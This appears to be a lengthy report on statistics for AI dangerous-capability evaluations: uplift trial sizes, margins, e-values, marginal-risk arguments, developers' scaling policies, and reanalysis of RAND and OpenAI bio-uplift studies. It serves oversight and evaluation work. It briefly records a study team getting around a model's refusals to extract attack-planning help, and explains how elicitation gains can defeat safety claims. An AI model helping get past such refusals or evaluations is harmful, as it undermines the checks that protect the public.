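If 5% succeed in both groups, each fraction in the square brackets is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and together they make 38. The true ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero, and the logarithm of 1.85 is 0.615, which squared is 0.378. The trial needs 7.85 × 38 / 0.378, or about 790 people per group. About 40 people in each group would then succeed, so this is nearly the same calculation as the event counts for diabetes drugs, with successes in place of heart attacks. If 40 people succeed without the model, the developer can make its claim when at most 49 succeed with it.

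That calculation assumes the model gives no help. If it actually raises the success rate by a fifth, from 5% to 6%, the trial needs about 1,450 people per group to show that the uplift is below 1.85-fold. The trial also needs more people if participants work in teams. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the original 790 people per group to about 1,100.

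#### Easier tasks

A trial needs far fewer participants when more people can complete the task unaided, because there are more successes to count. But the maximum possible ratio of success rates also falls. The table shows both the trial size and this maximum. Its last column assumes that the model quadruples the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), however difficult the task is.

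| Success without the model | People per group for a 1.85 margin | Largest possible ratio | Ratio if the model quadruples the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,107 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 789 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 374 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 166 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 63 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 42 | 2 | 1.6 |

The problem starts well before the model reaches the ceiling. With the same help, the ratio is 3.5 on the task that 5% can do unaided, which is above the 3-fold hazard threshold, but only 1.6 on the task that half can do, which is below the 1.85 margin. A large enough trial on the easy task would therefore clear the model.

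A developer who wants to use an easier task therefore has to tighten the margin. If help multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, a 1.85-fold uplift at a 5% baseline corresponds to about a 1.32-fold uplift at a 50% baseline. By the same formula, the 1.32-fold margin requires about 205 people per group. This is far fewer than 789, but the smaller sample is justified only if the factor is constant, which the developer would have to check on tasks of different difficulty.

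### When the harm is very rare

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks when the number of runs needed becomes impossible to carry out. The paper is mainly about benchmarks of harmful requests, and Kaur defines the harm rate as the share of prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer under a particular scoring rule. The rate reflects willingness as well as ability, but the same arithmetic works for the success rate on a dangerous task.

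Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate that is a fraction r of it. In most of the examples r is one half. If the model gives no harmful answer to n independent prompts, the odds in favor of the elevated rate change by a factor of

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds of the elevated rate relative to the acceptable one by 0.073. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, so the clean result is hardly any evidence against the elevated rate.

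Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds on a given testing budget. For a developer hoping to show safety, that result is a clean sheet on the largest benchmark it can afford. If the developer can afford N prompts and the evidence has to multiply the odds by τ or less, the lowest harm rate it can deal with is about

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With a budget of 100,000 prompts, halving the odds requires a harm rate of at least 1.4 in 100,000, and reducing them a hundredfold requires at least 9 in 100,000. Below these thresholds, no benchmark within the budget can provide that much evidence, however varied its prompts. A stricter scoring rule can raise the rate above the thresholds by counting more answers as harmful. Kaur does not claim that chemical, biological or nuclear harms fall below them, since nobody has reliable rates for those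 harms.

Kaur acknowledges that the formula is a version of the rule of three, and it becomes 3/N when the acceptable rate is zero and τ is 0.05. Distinguishing a rate from half that rate takes twice as many prompts as distinguishing it from zero. Kaur's contribution is to apply the rule to what developers publish. Kaur examined eight test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 would give none on AdvBench 59% of the time. None of the suites had 80% power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

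#### A clean result against one failure

Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The two are equally strong at a harm rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which for 520 prompts is 0.13%. Above that rate the clean result is stronger, and below it the single harmful answer is. Kaur gives the example of a 1% rate, at which the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence.

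At a 1% rate, even a single harmful answer is evidence of safety. A model with the elevated rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts and a model with the acceptable rate between two and three, so seeing only one reduces the odds of the elevated rate almost sevenfold. Kaur notes that the direction changes at twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27% for 520 prompts. Below 0.27%, a single failure counts against the model, but a clean result is stronger evidence in the other direction until the rate falls to about 0.13%. At lower rates, which probably include the most serious harms, the failure is the stronger evidence. If it is genuine, it also proves that the model can produce the output.

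#### Better attacks instead of more prompts

Evaluators can get past the boundary by using a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have a capability and appears to succeed against 10% of those that do not. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model has the capability by nine. Kaur calculates that a benchmark at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign instead appears to succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one in the first case, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a campaign useful.

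The 90% success rate has to be measured on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Even ten successes on ten controls are compatible with a true rate of 74%, at which one failed campaign reduces the odds that the capability is present only about 3.5-fold.

### How strict to be

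By convention, absence claims about repeated runs commonly allow a 5% chance of error, and drug regulators usually allow 2.5% for non-inferiority trials. A stricter standard requires fewer extra trials than many developers might expect. The table shows the effect for a 5% margin on runs with no successes, and for the uplift trial with a 5% baseline and a 1.85 margin.

| Chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the margin | Runs | People per group |
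|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 621 |
| 2.5% | 72 | 789 |
| 1% | 90 | 1,008 |
| 0.1% | 135 | 1,553 |

Reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.1% takes a little over twice as many runs, but lowering the margin from 5% to 1% takes five times as many. Where runs are cheap, a 1% margin seems sensible for a capability that could cause severe harm.

Kaur derives the standard from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that it is dangerous are O, the evidence has to multiply those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. For a regulator who thinks the release is 100 times as bad and starts from even odds, that is 0.01. Meeting this standard takes about 914 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and about 92,000 at 0.01%. The 100 is a judgment, but a regulator can defend it more easily than an unexplained 5%.

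The gap between the margin and the hazard threshold does not provide the extra strictness, because the developer has already used it for the elicitation and transfer allowances. In the uplift trial with 790 people per group, a model with 3-fold uplift on the proxy task has only about a one in a million chance of passing. But if the allowances are accurate, a model at the margin is really at the hazard threshold, and its chance of passing is the full 2.5%.

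Testing several capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the margin for ten capabilities and the developer tests each at 5%, that chance is 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include two corrections for testing many capabilities. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each of ten tests runs at 0.5%, and a 5% margin needs 104 clean runs instead of 59. The Simes correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, and so on up to 5%. It is less demanding, but on its own it shows only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent.

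As in a QT study, a developer needs no correction for multiple testing if it releases the model under lighter safeguards only when every test passes. The correction matters when passing the test for one capability is enough to remove the safeguards against the related harm.

### When the number is out of reach

Few developers will recruit 1,580 people for one trial, and those who cannot should look first for a more efficient measure. If examiners mark protocols on a scale and the margin is half a standard deviation, the trial needs only about 63 people per group for the same error rate and power. The main difficulty is then explaining why a difference of that size is harmless.

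Splitting a task into stages can also reduce the number of people needed, depending on how the developer combines the results. Suppose a task has three stages, each of which 30% of unaided people complete, so that 2.7% complete the whole task. A trial of the whole task at the 1.85 margin needs about 1,500 people per group. If each stage must instead pass its own margin of 1.23, so that the three multiply to 1.85, the developer needs about 870 people per group at every stage, or 2,600 per group in all. Separate bounds make the test too strict because they guard against chance skewing all three results in the same direction at once, which is unlikely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of combining several rule-of-three bounds, because their pessimism compounds.

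The developer can instead add the logarithms of the three estimated ratios and calculate one confidence interval for the sum. This needs about 290 people per group at each stage, or 870 per group across the three stages, which is little more than half the size of the whole-task trial. The method assumes that the chances at each stage multiply and that different people take part in each stage. If people who complete the first stage with the model's help learn something that makes the second easier, the sum will be too low.

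If no better measure is available, the developer should accept an undetermined result and add the safeguards rather than widen the margin to fit the sample. For harms too rare for any benchmark, Kaur thinks the developer should say that clean results cannot support the claim and name the other evidence it relies on. If a harm has a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer that has run AdvBench could truthfully report that the rate is below 1 in 174.

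## Fixing the margin in advance and deciding when the claim lapses

A developer that cannot recruit enough people may be tempted to wait for the results and then choose a margin that fits them. Suppose it runs the uplift trial from the worked example, with 790 novices in each group and a margin of 1.85. Forty people succeed without the model and 72 with it. The observed uplift is 1.8-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.6. The upper bound is above the margin, so the result is undetermined. The developer then reasons that only a 3-fold uplift would be dangerous, changes the margin to 3 and reports that the model has passed.

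The claim that uplift on this task is below 3 is as reliable as if the tester had chosen that margin in advance, because the interval is the same. But the new margin reflects only what the trial happened to exclude, not what the developer would treat as negligible. If the bound had been 4.1, the same tester could have argued for a margin of 5, so no result would ever count against the model.

The new margin also removes the allowances for elicitation and transfer. The hazard threshold of 3 applies to the real task, where uplift may be 1.3 × 1.25 times as large as the testers measured. With a bound of 2.6 on the proxy task, uplift on the real task could therefore be as high as about 4.2. In a trial of this size, a model whose true uplift on the proxy is 1.85 has a 2.5% chance of passing at the original margin and about a 72% chance at a margin of 3.

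### What the European regulator objects to

The European Medicines Agency treats the margin as part of a trial's design, so the company has to set it beforehand. Its draft guideline "strongly" discourages companies from setting or changing a margin afterwards, because they would find it hard to show convincingly that the data had not influenced the choice. Even if the tester in the example sincerely believes that 3 is the right margin, outsiders cannot tell whether the tester changed it to suit the results.

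The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is especially wary of companies that try to rescue a failed trial. A company sets out to show that its drug is better than the old one, finds no significant difference, and then says it was testing whether the drug was nearly as good. An AI developer would be doing the same if it ran a study to measure how much a model helps, found no significant difference, and then announced a margin just above the upper end of the confidence interval. EMA also rejects such a switch because the comparator may be unsuitable and because the investigators may not have guarded against problems such as patients skipping their medicine, which do more damage in a non-inferiority comparison than in a superiority one.

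EMA also says that companies should typically draw conclusions from the margin they specified, not from the interval they observed. Its statistical reason is that reading a conclusion off the edge of the interval amounts to testing smaller and smaller margins until one fails, which can cause trouble when a trial has several outcomes. This is harmless for a single outcome, since an upper bound of 1.7 rules out 3-fold, 2-fold and 1.8-fold uplift all at once.

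Suppose a plan first tests whether a model's help with growing a microbe is below 1.85-fold, and tests its help with purifying the microbe only if the first test passes. Each test has a 2.5% chance of error, and the fixed order keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 2.5%. Now suppose the true uplift on the growing task is 1.6, and the testers add an unplanned claim that it is below 1.5 whenever the interval allows. The purifying claim and the 1.5 claim could then both be false, and the total chance of making a false claim can approach 5%.

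### Reporting the bound instead of a verdict

Koobs and Koning argue that in most cases regulators should ask for the upper confidence bound instead of a verdict at a fixed margin. For the trial above, investigators would report that uplift on the proxy is below 2.6, with 97.5% confidence. That guarantee holds if they chose the confidence level before seeing the data.

Statisticians had already rejected this idea as a formal method. According to Koobs and Koning, Ng objected in 2003 that a margin taken from the data would not hold up reliably if the experiment were repeated. If the true uplift were exactly the 1.8 that the trial observed, a second trial would produce a bound below 2.6 only about half the time. Campbell and Gustafson objected in 2021 that such a test cannot fail, because investigators who set the margin at the edge of the interval will always reject the hypothesis that the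 effect is larger than the margin.

Koobs and Koning accept that nobody can control the error rate of a test built this way, but deny that this matters. They compare methods by how useful each is for making a decision, and prove a result about the losses that can follow.

If a decision does more harm the larger the true uplift is, the decision maker can calculate the harm as if the uplift equaled its upper bound. The actual harm can exceed that figure only if the true uplift exceeds the bound, which happens in at most 2.5% of trials. In the worked example, the probability of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000 per year without the model, and the upper bound on uplift is 2.6. At that bound, releasing the model with light safeguards would add 1.6 in 1,000. With stronger safeguards that blocked 90% of the model's help, it would add 0.16 in 1,000. Both figures are upper limits with 97.5% confidence,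 whichever option the decision maker picks and however much the data influenced the choice. Including the allowances for elicitation and transfer raises them to about 3.2 and 0.32 in 1,000.

A pass at a margin of 3 tells the decision maker less than the bound itself, because bounds of 2.9 and 1.2 both pass. Knowing only that the result passed would be enough if the harm jumped at exactly 3, but Koobs and Koning doubt that many real losses work like this, because people would then find it much easier to say what the margin should be.

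#### Browsing confidence levels

The guarantee fails if the investigators choose the confidence level after looking at the results. In the trial with 40 and 72 successes, the upper bound is 2.6 at 97.5% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 2.1 at 80%. It drops below 1.85 only at about 55%. Few readers would accept a claim made with 55% confidence, but subtler choices also undermine the guarantee.

Imagine a tester who looks at the bounds for 99%, 95% and 90% confidence and reports the highest level at which the bound is below the margin. If the model is exactly at the margin, any such claim is false. The tester will claim 99% confidence in 1% of trials, 95% in another 4%, and 90% in another 5%. To measure the damage, we can count a false claim as 100 if the tester made it with 99% confidence, 20 at 95% and 10 at 90%, so that overconfident mistakes weigh more. A tester who had committed to 95% would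 make a false claim in 5% of trials, for an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 per trial. The browsing tester averages

0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.3.

Koobs and Koning require this quantity to be at most 1 however the tester chooses the level, and they achieve this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 over repeated trials if the hypothesis being tested is true. The likelihood ratio in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test works the same way. To claim at 95% confidence that uplift is below some level, the tester needs an e-value of at least 20 against the hypothesis that uplift is at or above that level. For 99% confidence, the e-value must be at least 100.

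A false claim at 95% therefore counts as 20 only when the e-value was at least 20, and one at 99% counts as 100 only when the e-value was at least 100. The count never exceeds the e-value, which averages at most 1, so the average count is also at most 1. The tester can compute the bounds for every confidence level and look at them all before picking one.

This freedom makes the bound higher. The table uses a trial in which 40 people in each group succeeded, so the observed uplift is 1. It assumes that the tester designed the e-value before the trial to be most sensitive when the model gives no help, and it uses the normal approximation.

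| Confidence | Ordinary upper bound | Bound from e-values |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 1.43 | 1.70 |
| 97.5% | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 1.66 | 1.94 |

Either method supports a claim at the 1.85 margin with 97.5% confidence, though the e-value bound only barely does. For the trial with 72 successes, the 97.5% bound is about 3.9 with the e-value and 2.6 with the ordinary method. The e-value bound is higher because the e-value was designed for a model that gives no help, and the model in this trial did help.

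Testers can multiply e-values from independent trials, as they can for successive batches of runs. E-values of 5 and 8 against the hypothesis that uplift is at least 1.85 multiply to 40, which is enough to reject it with 97.5% confidence, although neither trial was enough alone. If the 5 and the 8 come from two ways of scoring the same trial, testers can instead average them with weights chosen beforehand. Equal weights give 6.5. Averaging removes the temptation to report only the more favorable scoring.

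### When the developer is also the judge

Koobs and Koning illustrate their proposal with a regulator who recommends how much of a food people should eat when the amount of a harmful substance in it is uncertain. The regulator has no stake in the food. In an AI release, the same company usually runs the tests, decides whether the result is good enough and earns money if it is.

Their guarantee covers every decision, but it takes the decision maker's view of the harm as given. In the example above, the developer had agreed to tolerate an added annual risk of 2 in 1,000. A release with light safeguards would add 1.6 in 1,000 without the allowances and 3.2 with them. If the developer can reconsider the allowances after seeing the bound, it can decide that its testers' elicitation was excellent and lower the allowances until the release is acceptable. That would change the developer's own standard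 without invalidating the upper bound.

Participants in an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, disagreed about how much this conflict of interest matters. One objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models, because holding them back might endanger the company. Another replied that, under the policy they were discussing, the chief executive would only approve or reject a report, which had to argue that the model was below the threshold. This constrains the chief executive only weakly if the report's writers can also decide what counts as below the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate.

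Before the test, a developer judging its own model should commit to a margin, the measure, the confidence level, the allowances and what it will do if the model fails. It should publish the upper bound alongside the verdict so that readers who judge the harm differently can apply their own margin.

A fixed margin also suits if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these as the principle of its original policy, under which a model that exceeded a capability level would trigger stricter safeguards.

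In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a good argument for letting the tests change, but a much weaker one for leaving the margin open, since a developer that adopts a better test can still record a margin for it before running it. The hazard threshold, defined in terms of real harm, can stay the same throughout.

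### Comparators that drift

A margin can become too loose even if nobody changes it. Suppose drug A is 10 points better than placebo, and each later drug only has to be within 4 points of the one before it. Drugs B, C and D are each 3 points worse than the one before, so all three pass. D is only 1 point better than placebo, and the next drug could be 2 points worse than placebo and still pass, a decline trialists call biocreep.

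The European draft contains two rules that work against it. A company has to estimate the comparator's effect from placebo-controlled trials, and drugs B, C and D have none in this example. And if the company wants to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than existing treatment, the comparator should usually be the best treatment available.

The constancy assumption can also fail while a trial is under way. EMA therefore expects companies to check afterwards whether the comparator performed as it did in the older trials. If it did not, the margin they specified may no longer be appropriate. The agency considers this check especially important when the confidence interval ends close to the margin.

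Uplift trials have a similar problem, because the performance of the control group, which works without the model, changes over time. OpenAI compares biological uplift with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But novices recruited today may have learned laboratory methods from a chatbot, and the web pages they consult may be better too. If these changes raise the unaided success rate from 5% to 10%, a model that brings people to 15% appears to give 1.5-fold uplift, although it would have given 3-fold uplift against the original baseline. A developer can look for this drift by comparing its control group with control groups from earlier trials of the same task.

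### Judging a model only by what it adds

Some developers want to move the comparator deliberately. Under a marginal-risk standard, a developer judges a model by the risk it adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose.

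The argument for this standard is that withholding a model prevents only the risk it would add to what existing models already pose. Suppose a rival's public model has already raised the annual chance of a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 3 in 1,000. Compared with a world without AI, the new model gives 3-fold uplift and reaches the hazard threshold. But if its developer withholds it, attackers will use the rival's model and the chance will stay at 2.5 in 1,000, so releasing it adds 0.5 in 1,000, not 2.

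Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The slippery-slope objection is that every developer can make the same argument about every release. In the table, each new model adds 0.5 in 1,000 to the annual chance of an attack.

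| Release | Annual chance of a successful attack | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.0 in 1,000 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Third | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 in 1,000 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 3.5 in 1,000 | 1.17 | 3.5 |

Every model is well inside a 1.85 margin compared with its predecessor, yet the fourth reaches the hazard threshold. The ratio to the previous model falls as the total risk grows, so the later releases look the safest. Two companies with equally dangerous models can also each use the other's model as the baseline and conclude that their own adds no risk.

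The strength of the argument depends on whether the existing risk is unavoidable. Nobody can recall a rival's published model weights, so it would be unrealistic to assume they do not exist. But a rival that offers its model only through its own servers can add safeguards at any time, and a developer that had used that model to justify its own release would then be responsible for much more than 0.5 in 1,000. Raman and colleagues recommend judging increases in risk against "appropriate base cases", but a developer can avoid choosing one by reporting uplift over both a fixed baseline and the current alternatives.

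Anthropic's earlier policies did not rest on this kind of comparison. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records that the October 2024 version already contained a footnote about another developer passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite went further and turned some measures that Anthropic had presented as its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

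Under its current policy, if Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and list what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what others have done.

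These conditions make the argument visible, which is better than making it privately, but they do not cap how much risk a series of such decisions can add. The comparison also requires good information about rivals, which Anthropic admits elsewhere in the policy it will often lack. It says this about its promise to delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, but a company unsure whether it is ahead will also be unsure how much risk its model adds.

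OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

### Rewriting the threshold

Developers also change their thresholds, and Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording was about models that help moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which monitors changes in companies' documents. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing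 such weapons. It would have to enable a well-resourced team to design, test, produce and spread an agent that the team could otherwise manage only by recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

The new version is more precise, and a tester could do much more with it than with the word "significantly". Its footnotes describe the team as, for example, a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and put the number of specialists in the hundreds. The weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

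But the timing is awkward, because the change came a month after Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met the old wording if it was read literally. In the safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It said its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgment alone and did not repeat the earlier analyses.

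Anthropic may have meant this all along, and it announced the likely change beforehand. Still, a drug company that rewrote its margin after learning that its drug had failed on a literal reading would have a hard time persuading the European regulator to accept the change. A developer could judge the next model under both wordings and publish both verdicts. The change is a clarification for that model if the verdicts agree and a revision if they differ, in which case readers can see what it altered.

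The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it addressed the possibility that AI tools might greatly speed up research while progress from other sources slowed. If progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its old pace, and the tools doubled it back to that pace, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The rate has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without AI's contribution and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

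Anthropic once had a numerical margin as well. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the next threshold. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the number, which outsiders could have checked, with a requirement for informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities.

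These changes went through a formal process in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. A developer could add a rule that a new threshold applies only to models it has not yet tested. It could also require that any change be based on evidence unrelated to its own model's result, such as a better estimate of how often attacks happen.

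### When a claim lapses

The conditions stated in an absence claim do not last. Suppose the developer got the clean result in the e-value table, with an ordinary upper bound of 1.53 and a margin of 1.85. If new tools raise the uplift by 5% a month, as in the earlier example, the bound will reach the margin after

ln(1.85 / 1.53) / ln(1.05) ≈ 3.9 months.

The distance between the bound and the margin therefore determines how long the claim lasts. To keep a claim valid for six months at that rate, the developer would need an upper bound of no more than 1.38 on the day of the test. If the model gives no help, an 80% chance of getting a bound that low would require about 2,900 people per group instead of 790, so repeating the smaller trial may be cheaper.

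Other events can end a claim overnight.

| Event | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Outsiders publish scaffolding that raises uplift 1.2-fold | It stands, because the elicitation allowance of 1.3 covers the gain |
| A second improvement raises uplift 1.2-fold again | The allowance is used up, because the two gains multiply to 1.44 |
| The developer lets customers fine-tune the model | It lapses unless the testers had fine-tuned the model at least as well |
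| Token prices fall tenfold | It lapses if attackers can now afford more than the tested budget |
| The developer updates the model under the same name | It does not cover the new version |
| A rival releases a stronger model | It stands, but any marginal-risk comparison needs redoing |

A developer that uses up an allowance doesn't always need a new trial. With a bound of 1.53, a measured elicitation gain of 1.44 and the transfer allowance of 1.25, the uplift on the real task is at most about 2.75, below the hazard threshold of 3. The developer could reissue the claim with the new figures, but the new claim would leave room for only a further 9% improvement.

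A more capable successor needs its own evidence, but the developer may be able to reuse some of the old evidence. If a trial comparing the two models shows that the successor's uplift is at most 1.2 times its predecessor's, the two bounds multiply to 1.53 × 1.2 = 1.84, just inside the margin. (If each bound has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95%.) If a second successor's uplift could be up to 1.2 times the first's, the bound would rise to 2.2, outside the margin, and that model would need a full trial against the original baseline. Multiplying the bounds prevents the AI equivalent of biocreep, because each model's bound includes the uplift its predecessors may have given.

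Anthropic has changed its rules for retesting along with its thresholds. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late and concluded that the schedule made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. In October 2024 it moved to a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. This gave testers more time, but if improvements add 5% a month, a claim must now hold through a 34% gain instead of 16%.

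Version 3.4 of the policy ties the timing to published reports. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analyzed. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has covered.

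Both of these extra triggers depend on a new model. If outsiders discover much better scaffolding for a model that is already public, the policy does not require a new analysis until the next regular report, which could be six months away. A developer could close this gap by stating in the claim which events end it, for example "any published method that raises success on this task more than 1.3-fold".

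A developer can also stop relying on a claim before it fails. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the Opus 4.6 report the same day.

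## Published evaluations tested against a margin

Most researchers who have measured uplift ran superiority tests without first setting a margin, and reported whether the difference was significant. Their published figures are often enough to calculate the largest uplift consistent with the data, which a reader can compare with any margin. The upper limits below are from 95% intervals. Where a study gives no interval, the limit comes from simple arithmetic on its published figures.

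### Two early studies with no significant difference

In January 2024 two organizations reported that AI models had given people no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack. The first was RAND, a US policy research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three people to play attackers and write an operational plan. They wrote four scenarios and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models, A or B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

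Mouton and colleagues found that teams with a model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52 (p = 0.64). They concluded that, for the models, planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". They did not set a margin, and they wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Setting a margin would have required them to estimate that distance.

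The report lists every team's score, so anyone can calculate the intervals.

| Compared with internet-only teams | Observed difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models together | −0.22 | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Model A | +0.12 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| Model B | −0.56 | −1.6 to +0.5 |

If one point were the largest gain considered negligible, the two models taken together would pass, because the data exclude a gain of more than 0.8 points. With only 12 teams, an ordinary significance test would miss a true gain of one point about half the time. The interval excludes a gain of that size because the teams with a model did slightly worse than those without.

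But an attacker can choose the better model, so the average of two models is the wrong quantity to test. For model A alone, the data are compatible with a gain of 2 points, which would lift a typical plan from 3.5 to 5.5. On the experts' scale, that is a move from significant flaws to between modest and minor ones. At a one-point margin, the result for model A is undetermined.

Poor elicitation also limits the claim. Model A refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the web. When Mouton and colleagues noticed this, they added a team skilled at getting around refusals. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 in the study, which its members credited mainly to reading the scientific literature. Only four experts marked that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two further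 teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came lowest and third lowest. The experts could therefore distinguish strong teams from weak ones, but the study had no positive control to show that their marks would also rise when a team had help from a useful model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a second, larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks, and specialists marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

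With GPT-4, accuracy rose on average by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither rise was statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift", and added that the uplift was too small to be conclusive.

"At most" describes an upper bound, and a footnote in the study allows a rough estimate of it for the experts. The footnote mentions that the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. Assuming that this refers to the experts and to a one-sided test at the 5% level, the difference must have been at least 1.68 standard errors. The standard error was then no more than 0.88 / 1.68 = 0.52, and the top of the 95% interval is no higher than

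0.88 + 2.01 × 0.52 = 1.9 points.

The data exclude a gain of more than about 1.9 points out of 10 for experts. At a 2-point margin, OpenAI could have claimed that the uplift was negligible. At a 1-point margin, it could have done so only if experts' scores had hardly varied between people. OpenAI had not chosen either margin. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, and said it could not answer how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

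#### The argument over the correction

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, which researchers use to avoid false discoveries when they search through many outcomes with no clear hypothesis. He argued that the hypothesis here was obvious from the start.

The correction can have a large effect. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all 50, each test had to reach p = 0.001. With 25 people on each side, a difference had to be about 0.93 standard deviations to count as significant, compared with 0.47 without the correction. Marcus's objection is right, and it matters more for a safety study than for most others because each extra comparison makes a reassuring result easier to get. OpenAI noted that missing a real danger is probably worse than raising a false alarm,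 and that standard methods guard mainly against false alarms.

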